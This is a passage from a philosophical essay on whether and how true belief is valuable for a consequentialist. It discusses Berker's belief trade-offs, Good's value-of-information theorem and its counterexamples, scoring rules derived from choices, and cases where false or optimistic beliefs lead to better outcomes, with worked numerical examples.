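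The same kind of explanation threatens the belief that beauty is good in itself. If people have usually felt pleasure in the presence of beautiful things, they might come to think beauty good apart from the pleasure. A hedonist will welcome the conclusion that beauty is good only for the pleasure it gives, but a pluralist who stops counting truth as good in itself for this reason should be ready to do the same with beauty.

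Conditioning can explain how people come to like truth by associating it with pleasure, but it can't explain why they like pleasure in the first place, because it has to start from something they already like. Evolution might explain why they like pleasure, but a hedonist can still reply that having a migraine is direct evidence that pain is bad. Anyone who rejects that evidence has a reason to doubt every claim about intrinsic value, and so has no special reason to doubt that truth is good in itself.

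Wrenn can say that truth is in a worse position than beauty because people ought to give up something for beauty and nothing for pointless truths. But conditioning could also explain why people refuse to make that trade. They have learned from experience that attending to useless facts wastes time, and they may still feel this when told to suppose that no time is lost. If a history of useful truths makes the feeling about omniscience unreliable, a history of useless ones does the same to the feeling about headaches. Explanations that appeal to conditioning therefore weaken the case on both sides and give no independent reason to think that truth is neutral.

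Wrenn never concluded that people should care less about truth. According to Perrine's review of his later book, *The True and the Good* (2023), Wrenn argues that truthfulness is a moral virtue because it promotes more good overall than indifference to truth does, for instance by making people in a society more trustworthy. Truthful people value true beliefs, and he takes this to explain why true beliefs are valuable. Perrine objects that the value of true beliefs does not follow from the value of being truthful. If a demon will torment you unless you desire a saucer of mud, you have a reason to desire the mud, but this does not make the mud any better. A consequentialist can accept both Wrenn's argument for being truthful and Perrine's objection. Her view would then be close to that of Sidgwick, who also thought that people should love truth as an end although it is good only as a means.

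### A false belief that brings many true ones

If true beliefs are good and a consequentialist wants as many as possible, she may have to accept a false belief that leads to many true ones. Roderick Firth raised such cases in the 1970s, and Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, discusses a version by Richard Fumerton. In it, a scientist has concluded after careful thought that God doesn't exist. A religious organisation offers grants only to believers, and the scientist lies so badly that he can get one only by really believing. With the money he would discover many important truths and correct many of his errors.

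Suppose the scientist is right about God, and that a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2. Conversion then moves him from 1 to −2, a loss of 3. If the grant brings him 40 new true beliefs and replaces 10 false beliefs with true ones, he gains 40 + 30 = 70, so converting gives him a net gain of 67.

Berker thinks the belief would obviously not be reasonable or justified. He concludes more generally that whether a belief in one proposition is justified never depends on whether holding it would help someone to believe the truth about *other* propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after a complaint by critics of utilitarianism that a doctor who kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others ignores the fact that they are separate people. Almost everyone accepts some trades between people, but Berker thinks nobody should accept any in judging beliefs.

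He is arguing against theories in epistemology on which a belief is justified because of how well it serves the goal of believing truths and avoiding errors. Limiting the goal to important truths does not help these theories, since the scientist's discoveries may be important.

One reply counts only the value in the belief itself, not what the belief causes later. Another limits the goal to believing the truth *now*, so discoveries made next year don't count. Either change gives the right verdict on the scientist. Berker asks what reason there is, apart from avoiding the problem, to ignore a belief's effects, since someone who values a goal normally values whatever leads to it.

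Reliabilists have a better answer. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Believing whatever will win a grant is not a reliable way of finding out whether God exists, and the discoveries come later, from other processes. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, argue that reliabilism survives Berker's arguments unharmed. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?*, add that the objection uses "consequentialism" in two senses, and that reliabilism is consequentialist only in the sense that doesn't commit it to such trades.

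Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, rejects the comparison with ethics. He thinks "epistemic value" is only a placeholder in these theories, not a kind of value that people should maximize. On his view, justified beliefs are those formed in ways likely to yield truth, and nothing follows about trading one belief for another. Littlejohn reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the basic epistemic good is knowledge, and that knowledge isn't the kind of good to be promoted. Andow (2023) explores a theory modelled on Kant's ethics that would forbid trades between beliefs outright.

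### What is reasonable to believe and what is best to bring about

These replies may well work for theories of justified belief, but a consequentialist in ethics can't use them to avoid accepting the trade. She ranks whole outcomes, so if true belief is good in itself, next year's true beliefs count as much as today's. She also can't treat the value of true belief as a placeholder, because she has to weigh it against happiness.

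She doesn't need to escape, because she is answering a different question. Berker asks whether the scientist's belief would be justified, while she asks whether it would be best for him to make himself believe it, perhaps by going to services every week until he is convinced. Bondy's (2012) *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality* gives an example in which the two answers differ. Winston lives in a totalitarian state where people get into serious trouble for saying that they are not free. If he believes that he is not free, he is likely to say so. It would therefore be prudent for him to believe that he is free, but the belief would still be irrational, because all his evidence is against it. Both judgements can be true, since one is about his safety and the other is about his evidence.

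The scientist's conversion may therefore be the best act even though it leaves him with an unreasonable belief. But the total of 67 leaves out considerations that could change this. If the truth about God's existence matters 100 times as much as an ordinary scientific truth, he loses 300 units by converting instead of 3, and the grant no longer makes up for the loss. If the organisation would otherwise fund someone equally able, most of the discoveries would happen anyway. He may also get into the habit of believing whatever benefits him, which would harm his research.

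Something like this trade occurs in real science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher considered how researchers should divide themselves between rival programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme with nine researchers has a 50% chance of success, and a tenth would raise it to 51%. A rival with one researcher has a 10% chance, and a second would raise it to 20%. A newcomer who wants to be on the successful team should join the larger programme. But if at most one programme can succeed, the community's chance of finding an answer rises by 10 percentage points if she joins the smaller one and by only 1 point if she joins the larger. Miriam Solomon argues that in geology, bias and a reluctance to give up old beliefs kept researchers spread across different theories and so contributed to the discovery of plate tectonics.

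A historian can call a stubborn geologist's beliefs unreasonable and still be glad he held them. But scientists can work on an unpopular theory without believing it. Kitcher suggests that a desire for fame can draw scientists to neglected programmes, and a newcomer who joins one for that reason can know that it will probably fail.

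## What true beliefs are worth for action

Pluralists struggle to say how much a true belief is worth in itself. Its value as a means is easier to work out, because a consequentialist can compare how well people's acts turn out with and without a piece of information.

Suppose a driver is taking medicine to a village. The short road crosses a bridge, which she thinks has a 0.7 chance of being open. Taking this road produces 10 units of good if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, because she then arrives too late. A detour produces 6 either way. Without more information, she takes the short road, which produces 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If she can phone the village first, she will take the short road when the bridge is open and the detour when it is closed, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The call is therefore worth 1.8 units, all from the three cases in ten in which it changes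 her route.

Information can be useful without being certain. Suppose she can only ask a passing motorist, who is right 80% of the time. If he says that the bridge is closed, her credence that it is open falls to about 0.37 and she takes the detour. If he says that it is open, her credence rises to about 0.90. Asking him raises her average to 7.88, so his opinion is worth 0.88. But if he were right only 60% of the time, she would still be 61% confident that the bridge was open after he told her it was closed. The bridge road would still be slightly better than the detour, so she would take it whatever he said, and his opinion would be worth nothing.

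De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that this holds in general. Information has positive value exactly when it might make an act that seemed best stop being best. It is especially valuable to people who are undecided, because even weak evidence can settle their choice. The driver is undecided at a credence of 0.6, where the phone call would be worth 2.4. At a credence of 0.95, it would be worth only 0.3.

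### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle with Ayer's example of a racehorse, Eclipse. On the theory Ayer was criticising, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the news that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to everything known about the race. Both are correct, so it is unclear why anyone should bet according to the second rather than the first.

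In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by gathering free evidence before choosing. Others had found versions of the result earlier, including the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note from the 1920s.

Suppose someone must choose one of the acts *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and doesn't know which of the hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on is true. Let *u*(*j*, *i*) be the value of act *Aⱼ* if hypothesis *Hᵢ* is true. Before choosing, she can make a free observation that will have exactly one of the results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. For each act and each result, define

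*g*(*j*, *k*) = Σᵢ P(*Hᵢ* and *Eₖ*) × *u*(*j*, *i*)

This is the part of act *Aⱼ*'s expected value that comes from the cases in which the result is *Eₖ*. Adding these parts together gives the act's whole expected value. If she chooses without looking, she has to pick one act for all the results, so the best she can expect is

*N* = maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*)

If she looks first, she can pick a different act for each result. On learning *Eₖ*, she replaces her credence in each hypothesis with P(*Hᵢ* and *Eₖ*) ÷ P(*Eₖ*), a rule called conditionalization, and chooses the act that is now best. The chance of getting that result is P(*Eₖ*), which cancels the division, so before looking she expects

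*L* = Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*)

For each result, the best act for that result is at least as good as the act that is best without looking. Adding up over all the results shows that *L* is at least as great as *N*. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

For the driver, the parts are as follows:

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road | 7 | 0 | 7 |
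| Detour | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Best in each column | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking before acting to taxing each American state separately. If a government wants to maximize total after-tax income, giving each state the tax regime that is best for that state will produce a total at least as high as any single regime for the whole country.

Ayer asked about evidence people already have, whereas Good's proof is about evidence they could collect. Good replied that checking one's own records is also an observation, and usually a free one.

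The theorem concerns what people can expect given their own beliefs, and Ahmed and Salow note that a tip may still mislead them. If the driver asks the motorist who is right 80% of the time, there is a 14% chance that he will wrongly send her on the detour, leaving her 4 units worse off. Asking him is still subjectively right. If he is actually a joker who always says the opposite of the truth, she will take the detour when the bridge is open and the bridge road when it is closed. Her average then falls from 7 to 4.2, even though she reasoned correctly.

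A guarantee about actual results requires that an agent's credences match the world. According to Torsell, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued in 1931 that if a bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the events she bets on, more evidence never lowers her actual winnings over a series of bets. In one of Hosiasson's examples, 3 in 13 cards in a pack are court cards (jacks, queens and kings), but only 1 in 5 of the cards with a certain mark are. Suppose a dealer charges 22 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on a court card. Someone who notices the mark will refuse the bet, but someone who overlooks it will buy the bet and lose about $20 over a thousand marked cards.

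### Measuring accuracy by choices

The same kind of calculation can measure the value of a credence. Suppose a stranger offers Lena a bet that pays 1 unit if it rains tomorrow, at a price *q* that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Lena's credence in rain is *c*, and she buys the bet if *c* is higher than *q*.

If it does rain, someone with perfect knowledge would have bought the bet at any price and gained 1 − *q*. Lena misses this gain whenever the price is above *c*. Averaged over all the prices, her loss compared with perfect knowledge is

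∫ from *c* to 1 of (1 − *q*) d*q* = (1 − *c*)² ÷ 2

If it stays dry, someone with perfect knowledge would never have bought. Lena buys and loses *q* whenever the price is below *c*, so her average loss is

∫ from 0 to *c* of *q* d*q* = *c*² ÷ 2

These losses are half the squared gaps between credence and truth that make up the Brier score. With a credence of 0.9, Lena loses 0.005 if it rains and 0.405 if it doesn't. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gets the full Brier score by doubling the bet to $2 and making every price between $0 and $2 equally likely.

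Deriving the score from choices also explains why it squares the gap. If Lena's credence in rain is *p* and she considers acting on *c* instead, she expects to lose *p*(1 − *c*)² ÷ 2 + (1 − *p*)*c*² ÷ 2. This is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so she never expects to do better by acting on a credence other than her own. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. The unsquared gap between credence and truth is not a proper scoring rule, because at a credence of 0.7 Lena expects a gap of 0.42, but she would expect only 0.3 if she pretended to be certain of rain.

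Measuring inaccuracy by the plain gap between credence and truth gives stranger results when there are several possibilities. In Levinstein's example, one ball will be drawn at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who rules out all three colours, giving each a credence of 0, has a total gap of 1 whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a credence of one third has a total gap of 4/3, and so counts as less accurate. Epistemologists who value accuracy for its own sake find it hard to explain what is wrong with this measure, since it seems a natural way to measure distance from the truth. On the practical approach, the measure is wrong because nobody's losses from acting on their beliefs would follow that pattern.

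Real choices don't come at evenly spread odds. But any choice between two acts, one better if a proposition is true and the other better if it is false, has a threshold *q*, the credence above which the first act is better. It also has stakes. The driver's threshold is 0.6 and her stakes are 10, because taking the bridge road when the bridge is closed costs her 0.6 × 10 = 6, and taking the detour when it is open costs her 0.4 × 10 = 4. Let *m*(*q*) be the weight of choices with threshold *q* in someone's future, meaning how likely she is to face them multiplied by their average stakes. Her expected loss from a credence *c* is then

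- ∫ from *c* to 1 of (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q* if the proposition is true, and
- ∫ from 0 to *c* of *q* *m*(*q*) d*q* if it is false.

Schervish (1989) developed this result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* to compare weather forecasters and others who give probabilities. Levinstein uses it to argue that accuracy is worth having because it helps people choose well. The formulas turn any pattern of expected choices into a proper scoring rule, and nearly every proper scoring rule comes from such a pattern.

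People who face different decisions therefore need different measures of accuracy. If the weight *m* is the same everywhere, the result is the Brier score. If most of the weight is near 0 and 1, the result is close to the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. That suits a homeowner's credence that her house will burn down this year, because she will pay much more for insurance at 0.01 than at 0.0001. If most of the weight is around 0.5, as it might be for deciding whether to cancel a picnic, the spherical score fits better.

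The choice of accuracy measure can also decide which evidence is better. Levinstein imagines Alice, who thinks her baseball team has an even chance of winning tonight. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain. By the Brier score, looking up the pitcher is better, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 compared with 0.2 for the chance of certainty. By the logarithmic score, the chance of certainty is slightly better, with an expected penalty of about 0.55 compared with 0.56. A small chance of certainty is more useful to someone who expects to face choices that call for near-certainty.

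### Beliefs that bear on no choice

If *m* is zero over some range, it doesn't matter where in that range a credence falls. A driver whose only choice is between the bridge road and the detour does as well with a credence of 0.61 as with one of 0.99. If nothing she will ever do depends on a proposition, *m* is zero everywhere, and no credence in that proposition is better for action than any other. Levinstein contrasts rain with whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. People are far more likely to have to act on a belief about rain, so rain counts for much more in the overall score. Someone who is certain she will never have to bet on the sand gives it no weight, and someone who thinks she might gives it very little.

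A hedonist can therefore weight truths without a theory of which ones are important, using the choices people face and how much happiness depends on them. For a consequentialist, these choices include other people's, so a fact that is useless to a librarian may still matter because of what her readers will do with it. Nobody can raise the total value of their beliefs by joining them with "and", because each choice counts only once. Levinstein points out, for example, that someone who takes an umbrella in case of rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow", not on each separately.

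None of this shows that pointless truths have no value in themselves. Levinstein assumes that all value is practical, and sets aside the pleasure some beliefs give, such as the belief that your colleagues like you. A pluralist can accept that every formula above describes truth's value as a means, and then add *w* for each important truth.

Adding choices can make information more or less valuable. If the driver had a third road that was worth 9 whether or not the bridge was open, the phone call would be worth only 0.7, because she would lose less by not knowing. If she instead had to choose a route for a second van with the same payoffs, the call would be worth 3.6. De Lara (2026) proves a general version of this in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*. Every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if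 the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate, independent choice.

### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof assumes that gathering evidence is free and affects nothing that matters except the person's beliefs. The simplest way this assumption can fail is that gathering the evidence causes a loss. If the phone call delays the medicine enough to lose 2 units of good, the driver should not make it. Even when each piece of evidence is free, waiting for it may cause a loss. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that if more free information were always available, someone who insisted on having all of it would never act.

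Gathering information about something can also spoil it. Skyrms describes an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she first reads a summary that reveals the villain, she will choose the biography, although she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel more.

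Information can also do harm by changing what other people do. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose a flood will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, with equal chances for each. A whole crop is worth 10 units of welfare to its owner, half a crop is worth 8 and none is worth 0. If they agree beforehand to share the surviving crop equally, each gets 8. But if a surveyor announces which field will flood before they agree, the farmer whose crop is safe won't agree to share, so each farmer's expected welfare before the announcement is only 5.

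A farmer who learned this secretly would gain by it. He would sign if his own field was going to flood and refuse if it was not, averaging 9. But his neighbour's average would fall to 4, and the total from 16 to 13. Good's theorem is about how well the person who looks can expect to achieve his own aims, whatever they are, so it does not show that the information makes the outcome better overall. If the farmer cared equally about both of them, he would sign whatever he learned, and his knowledge would do no harm.

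### Predictors, risk and clouded judgement

Stranger failures arise when a person's choice is evidence about what she wants to know. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theorists weigh each outcome by how likely it is given the act. They take only the opaque box, because people who do that usually find the million.

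In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, you can look into the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable about people who look. Whatever you see, taking both boxes will get you $1,000 more, so you will take both. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so an evidential decision theorist refuses to look.

Causal decision theorists evaluate an act only by what it would bring about. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem, on which free information never lowers the expected value of a choice, holds for them as long as the information only reveals the state of the world. Schwarz doubts it. In one of his cases, a psychologist knows which of two boxes you tend to pick and has put $1 in that one. You can also read a note that names the box with the dollar, which you think is 90% reliable. If you choose without reading the note, you will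 get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and get the dollar only nine times in ten, because you will have abandoned an inclination that was a better guide than the note.

Other failures come from people's attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give more weight to worse outcomes than expected value does. Suppose the driver does this by counting the worst possible payoff in full and multiplying each improvement on it by the square of the probability of getting it. She is 95% sure that the bridge is open, so the bridge road is worth 0.95² × 10, or about 9.03, and the detour 6. A motorist who is right 90% of the time offers his opinion. If he says the bridge is closed, her credence that it is open will fall to 0.68. The bridge road will then be worth only about 4.6 to her, and she will take the detour. If she asks him, she has a 0.995 chance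 of getting at least 6 and a 0.855 chance of getting 10, which is worth 0.995² × 6 + 0.855² × 4, or about 8.86. This is less than 9.03, so she would rather not hear his opinion. His warning would make her avoid a road that she now thinks is worth the risk.

If she maximised expected value, she would still take the bridge road after the warning, and asking would do no harm. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that cases like this arise when the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable by the standards for judging beliefs. Bradley and Steele (2015) show that the theorem doesn't carry over to people whose credences are ranges instead of exact numbers, and favour decision theories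 that permit, but don't require, such people to avoid free evidence.

A consequentialist who maximizes expected value can ignore Buchak's attitude in his own choices, but not when deciding what to tell other people, who may overreact to a warning. Good's proof assumes that people are certain to respond to evidence correctly. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who has good reason not to listen to the sirens because he knows their song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous.

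In a case from Ahmed and Salow, looking is a bad idea even if you respond to your evidence correctly. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance tells you the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. If it is at an even number, an odd number seems twice as likely. You can bet on odd or even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, you think each has an even chance, so you buy neither bet. If you look, you buy the bet that now seems two-thirds likely to win, and you always lose your 60 cents.

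The example works only if you cannot tell exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that the glance had narrowed the hand down to 52, 53 or 54, you could infer that it was at 53, the only position that gives that evidence. The example therefore fails if, as it is natural to think, people can always tell what their evidence is. It also fails if the glance leaves you much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. In reply to the first objection, Ahmed and Salow say that philosophers have not settled how inexact perception works, so a theorem that depends on this is not the platitude it seems to be.

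### One truth among several errors

A true belief can also lead to a worse act when a person's other beliefs are false. Suppose a patient needs 200 milligrams of a drug that comes in 100-milligram tablets. The nurse wrongly believes that the dose is 100 milligrams and that each tablet contains 50, so she gives two tablets, which is the right number. If a colleague corrects only her belief about the dose, she will give four tablets, twice what the patient needs. If the colleague corrects only her belief about the tablets, she will give one, half what the patient needs. If he corrects both, she will give two.

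This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The nurse is sure that each tablet contains 50 milligrams, so she expects to gain from learning the dose. Her colleague knows she is mistaken, so he expects that telling her only the dose will do harm. The belief about the dose is very useful to a nurse who knows the strength of the tablets but dangerous to one who is wrong about it, so a person's beliefs don't have fixed values as means that a consequentialist can add up, as the pluralist adds up *w*.

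On Levinstein's approach, we score a person's accuracy about the proposition that their choice depends on. Whether to give two tablets depends on whether two is the right number. The nurse was right about that before her colleague spoke and wrong afterwards, so the partial correction made her less accurate for this decision.

Errors rarely cancel out this exactly. Suppose the nurse thinks that the dose is 400 milligrams and that each tablet contains 50. She will give eight tablets, and correcting either mistake would reduce that to four, which is closer to the right number. So the earlier example supports checking what else someone believes before correcting her, especially when her plan seems to be working, but it doesn't support a general policy of leaving people's mistakes alone.

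### Is it the truth that helps?

*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* sets out, in two steps, the usual explanation of why true beliefs are useful. First, if you correctly believe that an action will get you what you want, and you take it, you will get what you want. Second, true beliefs of other kinds are useful because people infer beliefs about what to do from them, and good reasoning from true premises leads to true conclusions. The nurse's case does not fit the second step, because only one of her premises was true.

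Wrenn points out that people can fail to get what they want even when all their beliefs are true. Someone who rightly believes that aspirin will cure her headache may take a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the bottle. A darts player who rightly believes that a bull's-eye will make the crowd cheer may miss. People can also fail because they make mistakes in reasoning. True beliefs can still make success more likely.

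Stich raised a deeper problem. Whether a belief is true depends on what it is about, and so on a mapping from brain states to propositions. Ordinary judgement picks out one such mapping, but there are countless others. One of them matches the ordinary mapping except that it swaps the propositions that Harry's plane leaves at 7:45 and that it leaves at 8:45. A belief is true* if the proposition that this second mapping assigns to it is true. Nearly all true beliefs are true*, and vice versa. But if Harry's beliefs were all true*, he would believe in the ordinary sense that the plane left at 8:45, so he would miss it and live. Stich therefore asks why anyone should want true beliefs when true* beliefs would serve them better.

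Wrenn replies that a thing can be useful even if something better exists. His moped may not be the best way to get to work, but it can still be a good one. People are also in a much better position to pursue truth than its rivals. Harry could know that true* beliefs would serve him better only if he already knew about the crash, and then he wouldn't need them. People can use evidence such as a printed timetable to find out what is true, but they can't know in advance which of the countless rivals to truth will serve them better.

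Wrenn uses the rivals for a different argument. Suppose one brand of hammer is blue and sturdy and another is yellow and fragile. The blue hammers drive nails better, but their colour doesn't help, because a sturdy yellow hammer would work just as well. Being sturdy "screens off" being blue, since once we know a hammer is sturdy, its colour makes no difference to the chance of success. Wrenn argues that being helpful screens off being true in the same way. A belief about how to get something is helpful if acting on it would get it, and other beliefs are helpful if they would lead the person, reasoning as she actually does, to helpful beliefs of that kind. Someone who acts on a helpful belief succeeds with probability 1, whether the belief is true or false. Wrenn concludes that truth makes no difference to success and so has no value as a means.

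But the same reasoning would show that sturdiness is useless. Call a hammer effective if it would drive the nail when swung. The chance that an effective hammer drives the nail when swung is 1 whether or not it is sturdy, so effectiveness screens off sturdiness. Yet Wrenn uses sturdiness as an example of a property that does help. The problem is that "effective" and "helpful" both have success built into their definitions, so once either is given, nothing else can add to the chance of success.

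Wrenn anticipates the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property. He replies that the ordinary mapping from brain states to propositions is just as messy, since beliefs about water, prime numbers and philosophers connect to the world in very different ways. He may be right, but a property that consists in leading to success explains nothing about success, however natural it is.

A cause can also have an effect through an intermediate step that screens it off. Flipping a switch makes current flow, which lights a lamp. Once we know that the current is flowing, we learn nothing more about the lamp from the switch's position, but flipping the switch still caused the light. Similarly, the driver's belief that the bridge is open is helpful because the bridge is open, which is also what makes the belief true.

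Wrenn compares truth to the colour of a hammer, which can help a shopper choose but doesn't help drive nails. He grants that people may well benefit from pursuing the truth. Even if he is right about what explains success, the phone call is still worth up to 1.8 units to the driver.

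## When a false belief does better: verdicts and evidence

People who know the truth can usually expect to act better than people who have to guess, but sometimes a person does better by being wrong. Harry survives because he is wrong about the time of his flight. Three other cases can be compared with his.

Walter is dying, and he enjoys thinking that the orchard he planted is still standing. The new owner has cut it down, but nothing Walter will ever do depends on whether it is there. Nadia overrates her chance of getting into medical school and studies harder as a result. In an 1877 essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, a shipowner has doubts about his old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown.

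The table gives each theory's verdict on whether the false belief led to a better outcome than the truth would have:

| The false belief | Hedonism | Preference theory | Pluralism that lists truth | Truth as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry's about his flight | Much better | Much better | Much better, minus the worth of one truth | Much better |
| Walter's about the orchard | Better | Better, unless he wants the truth more than the comfort | Better only if the comfort outweighs the truth | Better, but by less, if falsity halves his pleasure |
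| Nadia's about her chances | Better | Better | Better, minus a little accuracy | Better |
| The shipowner's about his ship | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |

The theories give different verdicts only on Walter, whose belief does not affect any action. In the other cases, a life or a career depends on the belief, and any plausible intrinsic value of truth is small by comparison.

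### Acts and blame

Whether someone acted rightly is a separate question. Suppose Harry has the wrong time because his friend told him 8:45 as a prank. Harry was right to trust her, both on his evidence and in fact. The friend's lie was objectively right but subjectively wrong. Many consequentialists treat blame as a further act and judge it by its own effects. Since nearly all pranks like this do harm, these consequentialists can be glad she lied and still blame her.

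Suppose Walter gets 10 units of pleasure from thinking about the orchard, and learning the truth would replace this pleasure with grief worth −4. A hedonist prefers the false belief by 14 units. The gap is 9 for someone who thinks falsity halves the value of his pleasure, and also 9 for a pluralist who values true belief at 5. All three think his nurse should not tell him the truth. Now suppose the thought is worth only 1 unit and the truth would not upset him. The hedonist still favours silence, by 1 unit, but the pluralist favours telling him, by 4. A preference theorist first has to ask whether Walter wants news of the orchard even if it is bad.

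Walter isn't to blame for his mistake if the trees were healthy when he last saw them. A hedonist may also decide not to blame a nurse who tells Walter the truth on principle, because a habit of honesty in nurses probably does good overall. Most of what patients believe about their lives affects some decision. If Walter were wrong about how long he had to live, for example, he might put off writing his will.

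Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. A consequentialist can agree that sending the ship without an inspection was subjectively wrong whether or not it arrived. But if it had arrived safely, she would have to say that sending it was objectively right. Ron, the patient who asked for a useless medicine because he thought it was the best one, also had a dangerous false belief. If he got that belief from a doctor he had every reason to trust, he did nothing wrong in forming it.

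The shipowner seems to have deceived himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a self-deceiver, at a minimum, as someone whose motives or emotions lead him to hold a false belief despite evidence against it. Philosophers disagree about whether people do this intentionally and whether they are responsible for it. A consequentialist can blame the shipowner without settling either question, as long as blaming him makes other owners inspect their ships.

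### The optimist who tries harder

A commenter on *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict*, a post on a forum about rational thinking, suggests a simple model of cases like Nadia's. A person's real chance of success is three quarters of the chance she gives herself, so if she is certain of success, she succeeds 75% of the time. The only accurate credence is 0, and someone who holds it is sure to fail.

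In a milder version, Nadia's real chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.4*c*, where *c* is her credence that she will. A credence of 0.5 is accurate, since it makes her real chance 0.5. If she is certain, her chance rises to 0.7. If a place is worth 10 units, her overconfidence adds 2 units of expected value. It also makes her slightly less accurate, raising her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.30. A pluralist would have to value a one-point reduction in that penalty at more than 40 units to wish she had been realistic. Nadia's later pleasure at getting in needs no discount either, because by then she will really have a place.

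But the same belief may lead her to act badly elsewhere. The commenter imagines someone offering her a bet that pays $100 if she succeeds and costs her $10,000 if she fails. If she is certain of success, she will expect to win $100, but if her real chance of success is 75%, she would lose $2,425 on average. Taking the bet is subjectively wrong even though it seems right to her, because subjective wrongness depends on her evidence, not on what she has talked herself into. Applying to only one school would be a more ordinary version of the same mistake.

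The commenter thinks people mostly avoid such mistakes by keeping useful illusions from spreading to their other beliefs and being wary of anything unusual. But this doesn't always work. *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, a study of positive illusions in different cultures, cites research in which people who rated themselves above average were willing to bet money on it.

Nadia may not need the false belief. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Why Truth?* discusses a job applicant whose inflated confidence helps him in an interview. The interviewer sees only how he looks and sounds, so the commenter asks whether something other than a false belief could produce the same manner. Nadia could likewise learn that applicants have a 70% chance if they study as hard as confident people do, and study that hard for that reason. She would then have both the benefit and an accurate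 belief.

Whether people can do this is partly a question of psychology. One reader of the forum post had long been afraid of approaching groups and got over it by thinking "they'll like you", although he admitted that one group in four might rebuff him. Another reader replied that he didn't really believe they would all like him. He had probably just stopped thinking about what would happen if they didn't.

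### How much optimism pays

Optimism can also make people better off when it doesn't improve their performance, because they enjoy looking forward to good things. In the economic model in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), people get happiness from what they expect as well as from what happens, but they also have to act on their beliefs. The beliefs that give them the highest average happiness over time are usually somewhat optimistic.

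A formula simpler than theirs shows why. Let *p* be the real chance of some good event and *c* a person's credence in it. Suppose that hoping for the event gives her pleasure worth *a* × *c*. Her error also makes her decisions worse. For bets at evenly spread prices, acting on *c* instead of *p* costs (*c* − *p*)² ÷ 2 on average, and we can multiply this by *k* to represent how much is at stake. Her total is then

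*a* × *c* − *k* × (*c* − *p*)² ÷ 2

As *c* rises, pleasure grows at the steady rate *a*, and the loss grows at the rate *k* × (*c* − *p*). That second rate is zero when her credence is accurate, so the first bit of optimism costs almost nothing. She should become more optimistic until the two rates are equal, which gives

*c* = *p* + *a* ÷ *k*

If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, the best credence is 0.6. Compared with an accurate credence, she gains 0.01 in pleasure and loses 0.005 through worse decisions. At 0.7 the gain and the loss cancel out, and at 0.9 she is 0.04 worse off than a realist. Higher stakes leave less room for useful error:

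| Stakes (*k*) | Best credence when *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1 | Gain over an accurate credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.00005 |

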